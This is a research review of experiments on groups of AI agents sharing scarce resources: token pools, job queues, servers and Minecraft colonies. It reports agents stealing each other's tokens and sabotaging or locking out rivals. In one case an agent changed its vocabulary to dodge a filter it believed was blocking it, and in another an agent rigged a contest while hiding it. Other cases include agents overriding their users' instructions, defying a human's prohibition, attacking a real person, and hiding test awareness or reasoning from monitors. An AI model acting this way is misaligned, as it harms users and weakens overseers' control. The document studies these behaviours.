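The agents could list, read and write files in a shared space, count their remaining tokens, and draw tokens from the pool. They could also take tokens from another agent by giving the drawing tool that agent's name. snats had allowed this by mistake and never told the agents about it, but left it in after they discovered it.

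| | First run described | Second run described |
|---|---|---|
| Starting tokens per agent | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Starting tokens in the pool | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Agents' names | Random strings of 64 characters | agent-1, agent-2 and so on |
| Messages | Files in a shared folder | Signed entries in a single file |
| Outcome | Agents raced for the pool, then began to cooperate | Agents emptied the pool, then took tokens from one another |

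In the first run, the pool gained 1,000 tokens after a minute and another 1,000 every five minutes after that. In the second run, agent-1 took 1,750 tokens from agent-3, seven-eighths of a starting allowance. While agents were taking one another's tokens, they promised in the shared file to cooperate.

The experiment shows that agents can discover and use an undocumented way to take a rival's tokens, but not how often they do. snats describes two runs and links to a third transcript, of a longer fight over tokens, but doesn't count outcomes across runs. The two runs also differ in allowances, names and messages, so any of these could explain why only one ended in theft. For example, it is harder to steal from an agent whose name is a random string of 64 characters. Cooperation also didn't break down over time, since the file names date the second run described about 18 minutes before the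 first.

The prompt also matters. These agents had no user and no work, and taking tokens directly served their only stated goal, which was to keep going.

### What changes when running costs tokens

When agents share a token budget, coordinating uses up the resource they are coordinating over. An agent that starts with 2,000 tokens and spends 100 on each message, including the reasoning behind it, can send only 20 messages.

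Messages between agents can be costly in ordinary use too. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026) examines one week of a small software firm's own spending. Turns started by messages from other agents accounted for 57% of it, and turns started by people for about 20%. The median turn started by an agent's message had a context of about 500,000 tokens, so even a short message could be expensive to process. The firm has since replaced some of these conversations with a lock that allocates machine capacity without discussion between agents. It is too early to tell how much this saves. These are one firm's figures, and some of the messages may have been worth their cost.

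An agent can also run out of tokens before it produces anything. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) found this with single agents building circuit simulations. With a limit of 115,000 output tokens, agents using the Flash-Next model passed 1 of 48 runs. In 26 of the 48, the submitted file was identical to the empty template because the agent had used up its budget before writing to it. About three-quarters of the local models' output was reasoning. A team with a small shared budget could spend it all on deciding how to divide it.

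The same study concludes that the budget enforced by the software mattered, not the one stated to the agent. If that holds more widely, a game that only describes a token limit may be a poor guide to how agents behave when a limit stops them.

Running out of tokens may also affect agents' incentives. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told their simulated households to maintain their own "operational continuity", which resembles the goal in snats's prompt. But a household that runs short of energy buys expensive power from the grid and still gets its next move, whereas an agent in snats's experiment can no longer act once the tokens run out.

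None of these studies separates the effect of a survival goal from the effect of a real cut-off. An experimenter could do so by giving two groups of agents the same prompt and token counter, but letting the counter stop the agents in only one group. If agents stole tokens equally often in both groups, the prompt's wording would be enough to explain the theft.

### MAC-Bench

*MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of agents on 48 tasks in business operations and software engineering. Of these, 38 involve shared resources or records that can change during the task. In 21 of the 38, separate branches of the work affect the same resource, so agents on different branches can interfere with each other.

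These tasks involve little rivalry, however. All the agents work towards one goal, and the examples that Chen and colleagues describe mostly concern consistency rather than shortage. In one, agents from the Meta-Team system handled bookings and calendars separately, and the dates did not match for 6 of 20 volunteers. Direct evidence on shared resources is also limited to six checks on four tasks, all using one underlying model.

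Tokens are the one resource that is actually scarce in MAC-Bench. Each task has a limit of 5, 10 or 15 million input and output tokens across all model calls. The agents in a team share the tokens they need to run, while a single agent gets the same budget to itself.

Three of the four multi-agent systems made less progress than a single agent with each of two models. The fourth, Meta-Team, had adapted on practice tasks beforehand and did slightly better than the single agent, achieving 23.9% of the goals against 21.9% with one model and 22.6% against 17.7% with the other. No system fully completed more than three of the 48 tasks.

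Two things could explain these results: coordination used up tokens that a single agent could spend on the work, or the teams divided the work badly. Each system attempted each task only once per model, and all systems had the same token limits. Running the teams again with a larger limit would help to separate the two explanations, because extra tokens should help much more if the teams were running out.

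## What agents do when they can run programs on shared machines

In the token-budget environment, an agent acts only when its model produces output, and it chooses from a short list of commands. Many working agents have a command line, so they can write a program, start it and leave it running. Such an agent has an *open action set*, meaning that its possible actions are not listed in advance and depend on its skill and its account's permissions.

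### What a running program changes

An agent can make requests far faster by writing a program to send them, because the program doesn't have to wait for the model between requests. If the model takes 20 seconds to read a result and respond, an agent that sends each request itself can make three a minute. A short program can easily make 30 a second, or 1,800 a minute, which is 600 times as many.

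A program that an agent has started keeps working while the agent is idle. The program uses no model tokens, so an agent that had used up its token budget could still take capacity from the others through a program it had left running. If the resource runs short, the program keeps following the same rule until the agent checks on it, which may be an hour later.

On a shared machine, an agent may also be able to reach other agents' files and programs directly. Agents in the token-budget environment stopped other people's jobs without consent, but they used a cancel command the experimenters supplied, and a log recorded each use. An agent with a command line can interfere in ways the experimenters did not anticipate and may not be recording.

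Agents often write programs when they can. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four agents had the single goal of defeating the game's final boss, which they did after 27 hours and 14 minutes. They wrote 2,783 programs along the way, about one per agent every two minutes and 20 seconds. Because they were teammates, they had little reason to use these programs against one another.

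### The flooded job queue

Anthropic gave agents job queues to manage on a system with finite bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they soon launched background programs that polled the system, submitting job requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Agents could not have made 2.4 million requests by sending each one themselves. At one request every 20 seconds, a single agent would need about a year and a half. A program sending 30 requests a second needs 22 hours, and ten such programs need a little over two hours.

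Anthropic attributes the flood to conformity among copies of one model. But agents that reasoned quite differently might also have flooded the queue, because an agent can benefit from polling faster than the others.

Suppose ten agents want places, and each free place goes to the first request that arrives after it opens. If nine agents each send a request every 20 seconds and the tenth runs a program that sends 30 a second, the tenth gets about 99% of the places. If all ten run such programs, each gets a tenth of the places, just as if all ten had sent a request every 20 seconds, but the system receives 300 requests a second instead of one every two seconds.

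An experimenter could separate the two explanations by assigning places in a fixed order and telling the agents so. Polling faster would then bring no advantage. If the agents still polled 30 times a second, the race for places could not be the reason.

Only one request in about 20,500 succeeded, but this ratio doesn't measure how much work the group lost. That depends on the system's capacity, which Anthropic doesn't give, nor does it report the number of agents, the length of the run or the number of runs. The 117 accepted jobs would be 97.5% of the optimum if the system could have accepted 120 in that time, but less than 10% if it could have accepted 1,200. The loss also depends on how many jobs were waiting, because if the agents had only 117 between them, every job got through.

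A flood of requests can reduce the number of accepted jobs in two ways. First, refusing requests takes processor time. At a millisecond each, 2.4 million refusals would use 40 minutes of it. Second, refused requests may count towards the limit, in which case constant retries can shut everyone out, as in the earlier sliding-window example. If neither applies, the polling is a nuisance to whoever runs the system but doesn't harm the agents.

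Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols. It expects the result to depend on the agents' prompts and motivations, and on how readily the model collaborates. It gives no figures for job queues with such a forum, which would be the natural comparison. The experiment therefore shows that agents can flood a queue when they can run programs but can't talk to each other, but not how often they do so or how much it harms them.

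### Three agents and one backend

In another of Anthropic's experiments, the agents had incompatible instructions. Three copies of one Claude model ran in Claude Code, each on its own *virtual machine*, a software-based computer that behaves like a separate machine. A fourth virtual machine held the backend (the server-side part) of an application written in Python. Each agent was told to move the backend to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

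With every model, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction. They protected their own work and sabotaged each other's, interfering with programs, blocking access and hiding what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended.

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to go on |
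| Truce | All three agents agreed on a resolution |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on when time ran out |

How episodes ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or without a settlement, and dozens remained unresolved. Most conflicts between Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 agents ended within two hours.

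In many of the truces, the agents wrote apologies, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. Truces also include some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 in which one agent won by force and later reversed what it had done. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often manage to lock the others out before they resolve the conflict constructively. Because the 98% figure covers only how episodes ended, it is evidence that Mythos 5 agents are very good at ending fights but not that they avoid starting them.

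A truce can also leave users without what they asked for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three languages. In one, the Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their instructions without asking their users. The agents settled the conflict peacefully but made a decision that belonged to their users, which Anthropic treats as a tension between autonomy and oversight.

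Counting finished work would not reveal any of this behavior. The backend can end up in only one language, so at most one of the three migrations can succeed. An agent finishes one migration whether it locks out its rivals or wins a contest. If all three agents stop and ask a human, they finish none, and this would look like the worst result if runs were scored by their share of the optimum. A testbed of this kind therefore has to record what the agents did to one another as well as what they produced.

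With 120 episodes per model, the differences between the best and worst models are unlikely to be due to chance. But all the episodes use the same task, and each group consists of copies of one model. Copies may agree more easily than agents from different companies. A useful further test would tell each agent at the start that two others have different instructions. If most of the sabotage then disappeared, the main problem would be a misunderstanding about who was changing the server and why.

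### Scarce capacity and conflicting goals

Agents behaved badly in both experiments, but they faced different problems. In one, they competed for a job queue's bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth would let more jobs through, and if the agents took turns, each would eventually be served. In the other, the agents had incompatible instructions, since a backend can't be written entirely in Rust and entirely in Go. Doubling the size of the server wouldn't change that, and if the agents took turns, each would undo the previous one's work. The conflict ends when somebody changes the instructions or an agent abandons them.

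The backend experiment is therefore weak evidence about what agents do when capacity runs short. It shows that agents can and sometimes will sabotage one another, and they might also do so in a shortage, but it doesn't show that a shortage alone would provoke them. To test that, an experimenter could give three agents compatible jobs on one server and vary only its memory or processor time.

### An accident in a shared directory

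Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes an accident that came somewhat closer to such a test. Anthropic used automated monitoring to review most of its internal use of Mythos 5, including evaluations, and found one case of agents fighting over a workspace.

The agents had mathematics problems to solve. A fault in their set-up sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they shared files, utilities and API rate limits. Anthropic observed that many of them stopped the other agents' programs and tried to protect their own, partly through disguise. The agents' instructions did not conflict, so in principle they could all have finished their work.

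Anthropic had not planned the fighting, and there was no control group. The agents shared several things, any of which could have led to it. Some agents may have been reacting to changes in their files. Others may have taken other agents for unwanted duplicates, since some agents wrote programs to remove duplicate processes. They may also have wanted more of the rate limit, which is the only one of these explanations that involves a shortage of capacity. An experimenter could test these explanations by running some agents in separate directories with a shared rate limit, and others in a shared directory with separate rate limits.

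Monitoring of this kind also can't show how often agents that share a directory fight, because it picks out striking behaviour and misses groups that share one peacefully. Anthropic calls such fights very rare in its internal traffic, but agents seldom share a directory by accident, so fights could still be common among those that do.

Some of the agents wrongly concluded that an automatic filter was stopping their programs because of certain words in their reasoning, and they changed their vocabulary to avoid it. In the backend experiment, agents mistook conflicting instructions for hostility. In both cases, the agents could see that something had interfered with their work but not why. In a real shortage, an agent whose program was killed for exceeding a memory quota might likewise blame a neighbour and retaliate.

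This may also help reconcile the accident with Mythos 5's record of truces. In the backend experiment, the agents often worked out that the others had their own instructions, and then they could negotiate. An agent that blames a filter doesn't know there is anyone to negotiate with. The accident may have led to the experiment, since Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use and calls both cases turf wars. However, it doesn't identify the earlier behaviour.

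Rivalry may not be the main cause either. More broadly, according to the system card, Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 does. In one case Anthropic describes, an agent edited a running job on its supervising agent's instructions, although both agents had noted that the human had forbidden this. An agent with this tendency might treat a neighbour's program like any other obstacle to its task.

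### Keeping to separate files

Agents can avoid interfering with one another by dividing up what they share. In another experiment, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository.

Larger groups merged a smaller share of their pull requests into the main version, and the share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, about 11 and 12 per agent, but closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

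Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. For each file, it takes the proportion that other agents wrote, and then averages across files, giving more weight to files that the agent mostly wrote itself. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores

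(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18.

An agent with a score near zero works almost entirely alone. Only Sonnet 5 combined a fairly high score with a high rate of merged changes. The other newer models avoided conflict by leaving less to share, much as separate quotas would, and so gave up most of the benefit of working together.

Anthropic also made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. This made little difference, whereas adding a lead clearly helped Claude teams in the token-budget environment. That lead had instructions on how to divide a scarce resource, and its teams had a measurable optimum to aim for. The agents building games had to decide what a good game was, and all the groups produced poor ones.

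### Fifty agents in Minecraft

Agents can also have an open-ended set of actions when the resources are simulated. *Agents in Games* (2026), by the start-up investor Y Combinator and its partner Olam Labs, describes a run in which 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents spent three hours in Minecraft with the goal "Build a thriving civilization." The agents could write and run scripts, send one another direct messages, look one another up in a directory and keep files on a shared computer. The wood and food are simulated, but the game keeps running while the agents think.

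Within 90 seconds, the agents had cut down almost every tree within reach of their starting point. If each response took 20 seconds, each agent would have had time for only four or five decisions. The households in the energy game could check the reserve before every withdrawal, but here the wood was nearly gone before the group could discuss it. Under a later written plan, agents were to replant saplings and search farther away instead of cutting the same area.

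An agent called Ada, whose name came first in the directory, wrote that plan. The others began asking Ada for approval, and Ada became the leader. The order of the directory thus gave otherwise identical agents different roles, somewhat as random numbers spread some models across two servers.

Food became the main shortage. An agent called Ines kept a queue of hungry agents on the shared computer and tracked what went in and out of the chests. About an hour into the run, Ines approved a withdrawal of one cooked fish and asked the recipient to leave the other fish alone. Ordinary Minecraft chests have no locks, so the rationing depended on the agents' cooperation.

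Unlike the agents at the job queue, these agents created rules for sharing. They also had a common goal and several ways to communicate, so the comparison can't show which of these prevented a free-for-all. It also doesn't show that the rules worked well, because this was a single run and Y Combinator doesn't estimate the most food the group could have produced.

The rules took effort. The 50 agents sent about 5,900 messages, roughly 39 per agent per hour. Faldor and colleagues' four agents sent 229 in total, about two per agent per hour, though they had a shared memory. Four of the 50 agents spent 11 minutes appointing one operator to spread a small amount of fertiliser on a single wheat field, according to *研究揭AI代理群Minecraft困境* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the experiment. The researchers call this a coordination trap, in which agents refine their division of labour and stop making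 progress.

The agents may also have made the food shortage worse by being too careful. Of the run's 34 deaths, 22 came on the first night, and afterwards the agents spent their nights crowded into shelters. After the third night, Ada told them to stop optional building and distant scouting, and to stay idle in closed shelters until they received short productive tasks. An agent that died came straight back and lost only what it was carrying. Faldor and colleagues' agents died 605 times on the way to their goal, about 24 times as often per agent-hour as the colony's 50 agents did. The two runs used different models, goals and group sizes, so this doesn't prove that more risk would have brought in more food, but the colony's hunger can't simply be attributed to the limits of the game world.

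Agents can also be wrong about what they are able to do. In a separate Minecraft contest between ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents and ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents, the tool for breaking blocks malfunctioned. According to 林, the GPT agents diagnosed the fault and shared a solution, while some Claude agents concluded that they couldn't break blocks at all. Because of the bug, those Claude agents chose from a smaller set of actions even though they still had the same tools.

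## Does real contention change how groups of agents behave?

The flooded job queue, the locked-out rivals and the disguised programs all come from testbeds with working machines, but the same behavior might appear in a simulation. A language model only reads and writes text, so if a simulator can supply the same text as a working server, agents should treat the two alike. Anyone who thinks that real contention matters in itself has to answer this objection.

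### The argument from text

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What a model writes depends only on the model, the text it has read, and chance.
2. Everything an agent learns about a resource, including refusals, delays and what other agents have done, reaches the model as text. (Some models also read images, but that makes no difference here.)
3. A good enough simulator returns the same text as the real resource would after the same actions, and equally often.
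4. Groups of agents therefore behave the same way with the simulator as with the real resource.

Let h be everything the agents have read and written so far. A model takes action a with probability π(a | h), and the environment then returns text o with probability P(o | h, a). The probability of a complete run is the product of all these terms. Replacing a real server with a simulator can change only P, so if P stays the same for every history that can occur, each run keeps the same probability.

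Premise 3 is the weak one. Suppose each reply from the simulator has up to a 0.1% chance of differing from what the real server would have sent. After T replies, the chance that the two runs have diverged is at most

1 − (1 − 0.001)^T.

The chance of at least one divergence is 1% after ten replies, but 63% after a thousand. Many divergences would be harmless, so these figures are upper limits on the difference in behaviour. Still, a simulator that is accurate enough for a ten-round game may not be adequate for a night of work on a cluster.

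If the argument works, it supports good simulators but not games that are only described in a prompt. A prompt that states a capacity and asks for GO or STAY is very different text from the errors a service returns, and the agents can take different actions in response.

### Actions, timing and side effects

In many existing testbeds, real systems let agents do more than simulated ones, but this has little to do with whether the resource is real. In the token-budget environment, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled one another's jobs even though the jobs never ran. A simulated queue could count 2.4 million requests as easily as a real one if agents could start programs to send them.

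Simulating an environment is difficult because the simulation must respond to every action an agent might take. An agent with a command line can write any program, and usually the only practical way to find out what a program does is to run it. Paliskara and colleagues had a language model write the replies to unexpected tool calls, which works for an occasional command but would not work for a thousand lines of code. Designers who want to let agents take any action therefore need real machines. They don't necessarily need a real limit on resources, because agents could run programs on those machines and send their requests to a simulated queue.

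Timing is a better reason to think real contention matters. A model gets information about time only from the text it reads, but timing determines which text it receives. In a race like the one at the job queue, the agent that sends requests most often gets most of the places. If the testbed instead waits for every agent and then assigns places by lottery, that advantage disappears.

A simulator can reproduce this too, if it counts the time each agent's model takes to respond. Few simulators in this literature count it, and in the token-budget environment thinking takes no time. It would be hard to simulate well what happens when the agents' own model calls go through the service they are competing for, because a shortage then also slows the agents trying to deal with it.

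Side effects are the strongest argument for using real systems, because designers can simulate only the effects they know about. In Zhang and Wang's experiment, a server stayed jammed long after a burst of requests had ended. A simulator that treated a retry as another request in an empty queue would have missed this. Premise 3 holds only if somebody already knows how the resource behaves, which people learn by running it.

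However, agents can also behave in surprising ways without a real resource. In snats's experiment, they stole tokens through a loophole that the experimenter had put into the software by mistake. Also, once somebody has found an effect on a running system, a simulator can usually include it. Real systems are therefore clearly better for discovering what can go wrong, but their advantage is smaller for measuring how often it goes wrong.

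### What agents believe and what they do

Agents may well behave differently when they believe the situation is real. But those beliefs also come from text, and an agent can mistake a real situation for a simulated one or the reverse.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise. The model tried to plant malicious code in the software of a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise, and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. It referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were simulated. In the follow-up tests, which were entirely simulated, it made the opposite mistake at least once, reasoning from a valid security certificate that it must be talking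 to the real GitHub.

Anthropic found four similar incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Agents may likewise not believe that a shared resource is real, even when the testbed enforces its limits.

Järviniemi and colleagues then reran the July incident. They stopped the transcript just before the attack, edited the summary of earlier work that the model would read, and let the model continue with a simulator answering its tool calls. The edits gave evidence that the target was a real, uninvolved person. With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it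 attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This gives the argument from text limited support. Behaviour from a real incident reappeared in a simulation, but there was only one real incident, and the researchers chose it because the attack had happened.

The gap between models' answers and their actions is more worrying for described games. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often continued an attack that they called harmful when asked. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. A described game is closer to a direct question than to a long task, so it may show what a model would recommend but miss what it does during one.

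But realism can't explain this gap, because the researchers simulated the task as well. The models responded differently to a direct question than to a long, half-finished task. None of this involved a shared resource, so we can only guess whether the same gap exists between models' stated intention to leave capacity for others and their use of a real queue.

### Comparing the evidence

Identical agents tend to make identical choices in every format, from described games to open-ended tasks. In one of Anthropic's multiagent experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. They could talk to one another, but all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. In another, agents had to build something impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images) or a compiler that can compile itself.

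Other behaviours have appeared only where the format allowed them.

| Behaviour | Described or simulated resource | Enforced resource | Realism or action set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding by identical agents | Ezaki and colleagues' roads and servers; Chong and colleagues' minority game | Anthropic's job queue, where agents adopted the same tactic | Neither is necessary |
| Using up a shared store | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' energy reserve | snats's common token pool | Neither is necessary |
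| Flooding | None in games with one move per round | Anthropic's job queue | Action set, together with a clock that keeps running |
| Interference with rivals | Cancelled jobs in Paliskara and colleagues' token budget | Anthropic's backend; theft in snats's experiment | Action set; a command line also allows disguise and lockouts |
| Failure to act | Inactive agents in Paliskara and colleagues' large teams; long waits in Hasan and BusiReddyGari's dining philosophers | Agents that gave up in Anthropic's backend | Action set, because waiting has to be an option; the clock may add to it |

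The behavior in each of the five rows can be explained without realism. Realism could still change how often these behaviors occur or how severe they become, but the existing studies differ in too many other ways to show whether it does.

The enforced experiments mostly used recent Claude models, while some of the described games used models as old as GPT-3.5. This difference matters because, in the backend experiment, changing only the model changed how most of the conflicts ended.

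Among the dining philosophers, changing only the prompt's wording cut one model's deadlock rate from 100% to zero. In Paliskara and colleagues' clinic, the most effective instructions told agents to always book a visit that day, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions raised success from 70.5% to 95.3% for teams of Claude Opus 5 agents and from 65.3% to 91.8% for teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents, which put both above their coordinators.

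The story around a task can also affect how agents behave. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same stages and the same four types of action, but with stories about a disease, a computer fault and a crime in a mansion. Across 1,890 single-agent sessions, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how agents gathered information as the personality in the prompt did. Agents talked more in the medical story, read more in the computer story and ran more tests in the crime story. In the medical and crime stories, sessions with more of the favoured action tended to go worse for two of the three models.

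If a study found that agents behaved differently in a game about sharing fish than in a test on a rate-limited API, the difference might be due to the fishing scenario rather than to whether the contention was real.

A message channel helped Opus 5 teams in the token-budget environment, but in the clinic they did better without one (81.0%, against 69.5% with it). The clinic's agents could already read shared patient notes, which probably made messages less necessary.

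Some experiments last a few dozen moves and others last several hours. Longer experiments give agents more opportunities to escalate a conflict, but also to end it.

The harness can also produce differences. In the clinic, it permanently removed any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. With GPT-5.6-terra and no message channel, this happened in 118 of 120 episodes. Calls to the removed agents then went unanswered, and at least 63 urgent patients whose callbacks went unanswered got no appointment in time. Someone looking only at the missed appointments might easily have blamed poor coordination.

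### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

No known study runs the same contest in both forms, with the same agents, capacity and payoffs.

The closest study is probably *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026). In it, 41 open-weight models played six games described in text, in groups of ten. In one game, each player takes up to 10 units from a pool of 100, and whatever remains benefits everyone. The same models then worked as four teams, one after another, to analyse data and write a scientific report. The teams paid for their tokens from one shared pool of between $0.50 and $10, and if the money ran out, the report stayed unfinished.

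The relationship between behaviour in the games and performance in the reports changed direction depending on the measure and the version of the game, though Kumar and colleagues conclude that the first robustly predicts the second. They scored each report from 0 to 1 on accuracy, quality and completeness. Taking one standard deviation more from the common pool went with a drop of 0.065 in accuracy but a rise of 0.651 in quality. In a version of the game where players could punish one another, it went with a rise of 0.020 in accuracy and a drop of 0.520 in quality.

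Regressions often produce large, opposite effects like these when two inputs are nearly the same, as the two versions of this game may be. The analysis also treats 3,473 conditions as separate observations, although each model's game scores are the same in all its conditions. Only 41 models provide data on the 11 predictors that vary between models, so the reported intervals must understate the uncertainty.

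One game, the *O-Ring game*, did give a consistent result. Players take units from a shared pool to improve their own work, and one weak contribution can ruin the outcome for everyone. Models that took more units wrote reports that scored lower on all three measures. But taking units isn't necessarily greedy, because under the game's formula, if all ten players take the same whole number of units, they fail unless each takes at least six of a possible ten.

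Asking agents to think about what others know and intend also carried over poorly from the games to the report-writing task. It moved their play in the games closer to the best outcome for the group, but in report writing it improved only completeness, by about 0.02.

Still, the study can't isolate the effect of using a real resource. The teams worked towards one report and took turns, so they had little reason to compete for the money. Writing a report about sensor data is also a different task from playing a game about a common pool, so the models might have behaved differently even if the token budget had been imaginary.

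### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would start with one contest and change one component at a time. Wang and colleagues' three matching games show that structural comparisons of this kind are feasible. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) made a similar comparison with single agents, testing them in a grid game with several realistic difficulties at once, such as noisy sensors and changing conditions, and then with each difficulty alone.

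The contest over Ezaki and colleagues' two servers would be a good one to use, because the harm from crowding can be measured. Suppose nine copies of one model each have 20 jobs to finish in 20 rounds. In each round, the larger server can complete six jobs and the smaller one two, so the group can finish at most 160 of its 180 jobs. Each agent earns its user one point per finished job.

The simplest version is a described game with both capacities stated in the prompt. The experimenter then changes four components.

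| Component | Simplest version | Changed version | Prediction if matching the text is enough | Prediction if realism matters in itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | A script decides which jobs succeed | Working servers with the same capacities accept or refuse them | No difference, as long as the messages match | Agents choose differently, even when the messages match |
| Action set | Larger server, smaller server or wait | A command line as well | Flooding and interference appear, even with simulated servers | They appear mainly with working servers |
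| Clock | One request per agent per round | Time runs while the models respond | A simulated clock that charges for thinking time has the same effect | Only real time has the full effect |
| Stakes | The jobs do nothing | Users need the results | Behaviour follows what the prompt states, true or not | Behaviour follows the true stakes, even when the prompt is silent |

The enforcement test needs the most care. The agents would still name a server, but the harness would turn that choice into a real request and report the result in the script's exact words. If a request hangs or a connection breaks, the harness has to send a new message because the script has none for those events. If behaviour changes only after such messages, the simulator was incomplete, and the change would not refute the argument from text. The experimenter could also have a separate model sort the messages into real and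 simulated. If it did no better than chance, an important difference in the text would be unlikely.

An experiment on stakes has to vary whether the stakes are real separately from whether the prompt says they are. Some agents would do real work under a prompt that calls it an exercise, and others would do an exercise under a prompt that calls it real work. Otherwise, a difference between the two groups might come entirely from the wording.

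Changing one component at a time can miss effects that require two changes together. For example, a polling program helps an agent only if the agent can write one and requests count whenever they arrive. Adding a command line to the simplest version would not cause a flood of requests, because each agent would still get one request per round. Adding only a running clock would not cause one either, because agents that send each request themselves are too slow. The experimenter should therefore also start from the version with all four changes and remove them one at a time. The two starting versions, four additions and four removals make ten conditions.

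The experiment should measure at least the share of the optimum the agents reach, the number of requests per finished job, and any action aimed at another agent. The experimenter also has to decide beforehand how small a difference between the two versions must be for them to count as equivalent, perhaps five percentage points of the optimum, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show equivalence.

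The results so far suggest that changing the action set would have a larger effect than changing the enforcement.

### Agents that recognise a test

All of these comparisons become harder if agents can tell that they are in an experiment, and they increasingly can. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. This doesn't mean the model was convinced that it was being tested, and the figure doesn't come from a test of shared resources.

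Järviniemi and colleagues point out that two kinds of suspicion can bias results in opposite directions. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse because nobody can get hurt, while one that thinks somebody is testing its conduct may behave better.

Across 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. It also tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect a test, so the improvement could come from better conduct, better detection of tests, or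 both.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed models' awareness of a test and decreased when they added it. The size of the effect in the newest models is unclear. Anthropic's investigators examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

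Reading the agents' reasoning won't catch every case in which they recognize an evaluation. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy institute's overview, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Models can also reason more without writing it down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, describes mathematics problems that GPT-6 Astra solved without any written working. The hardest would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve this way would take the student about 6.

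A prompt that describes a game by listing players, capacities and points is openly a game. An agent that recognises this learns nothing new about the payoffs, but its choices may not carry over to a situation that doesn't look like a game. It might cooperate because it thinks the game is a test of character, or take as much as it can because it thinks the game is a puzzle with a winning move.

Comparisons between conditions within a described game are more reliable than the absolute rates, because agents' suspicion that they are being tested cancels out if it is equally strong and has the same effect in both conditions. The effect of the regrowth rate in the energy game is probably reliable for this reason. Comparisons are less reliable when a treatment looks odd. For example, an unexplained random number in a prompt might itself make agents suspect a test.

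Enforced resources pass more of the checks an agent might make on whether its environment is real, since the server actually refuses requests and the files change. But an agent with a command line can also make more checks. It can inspect certificates, look for other users and notice that a supposedly busy company has no email. In a group, one agent can also share its suspicion with the rest. If each of 16 agents independently had a 2% chance of posting a suspicion, at least one would do so in about 28% of runs.

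Whether models suspect a test affects how to read the results from shared machines. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has noticed that it is in a simulation, partly because some models also claim to be in a simulation during real use. Good behaviour calls for more caution, so before concluding from the truces in the backend experiment that Mythos 5 is peaceful, one would want to know how many of the agents suspected a test.

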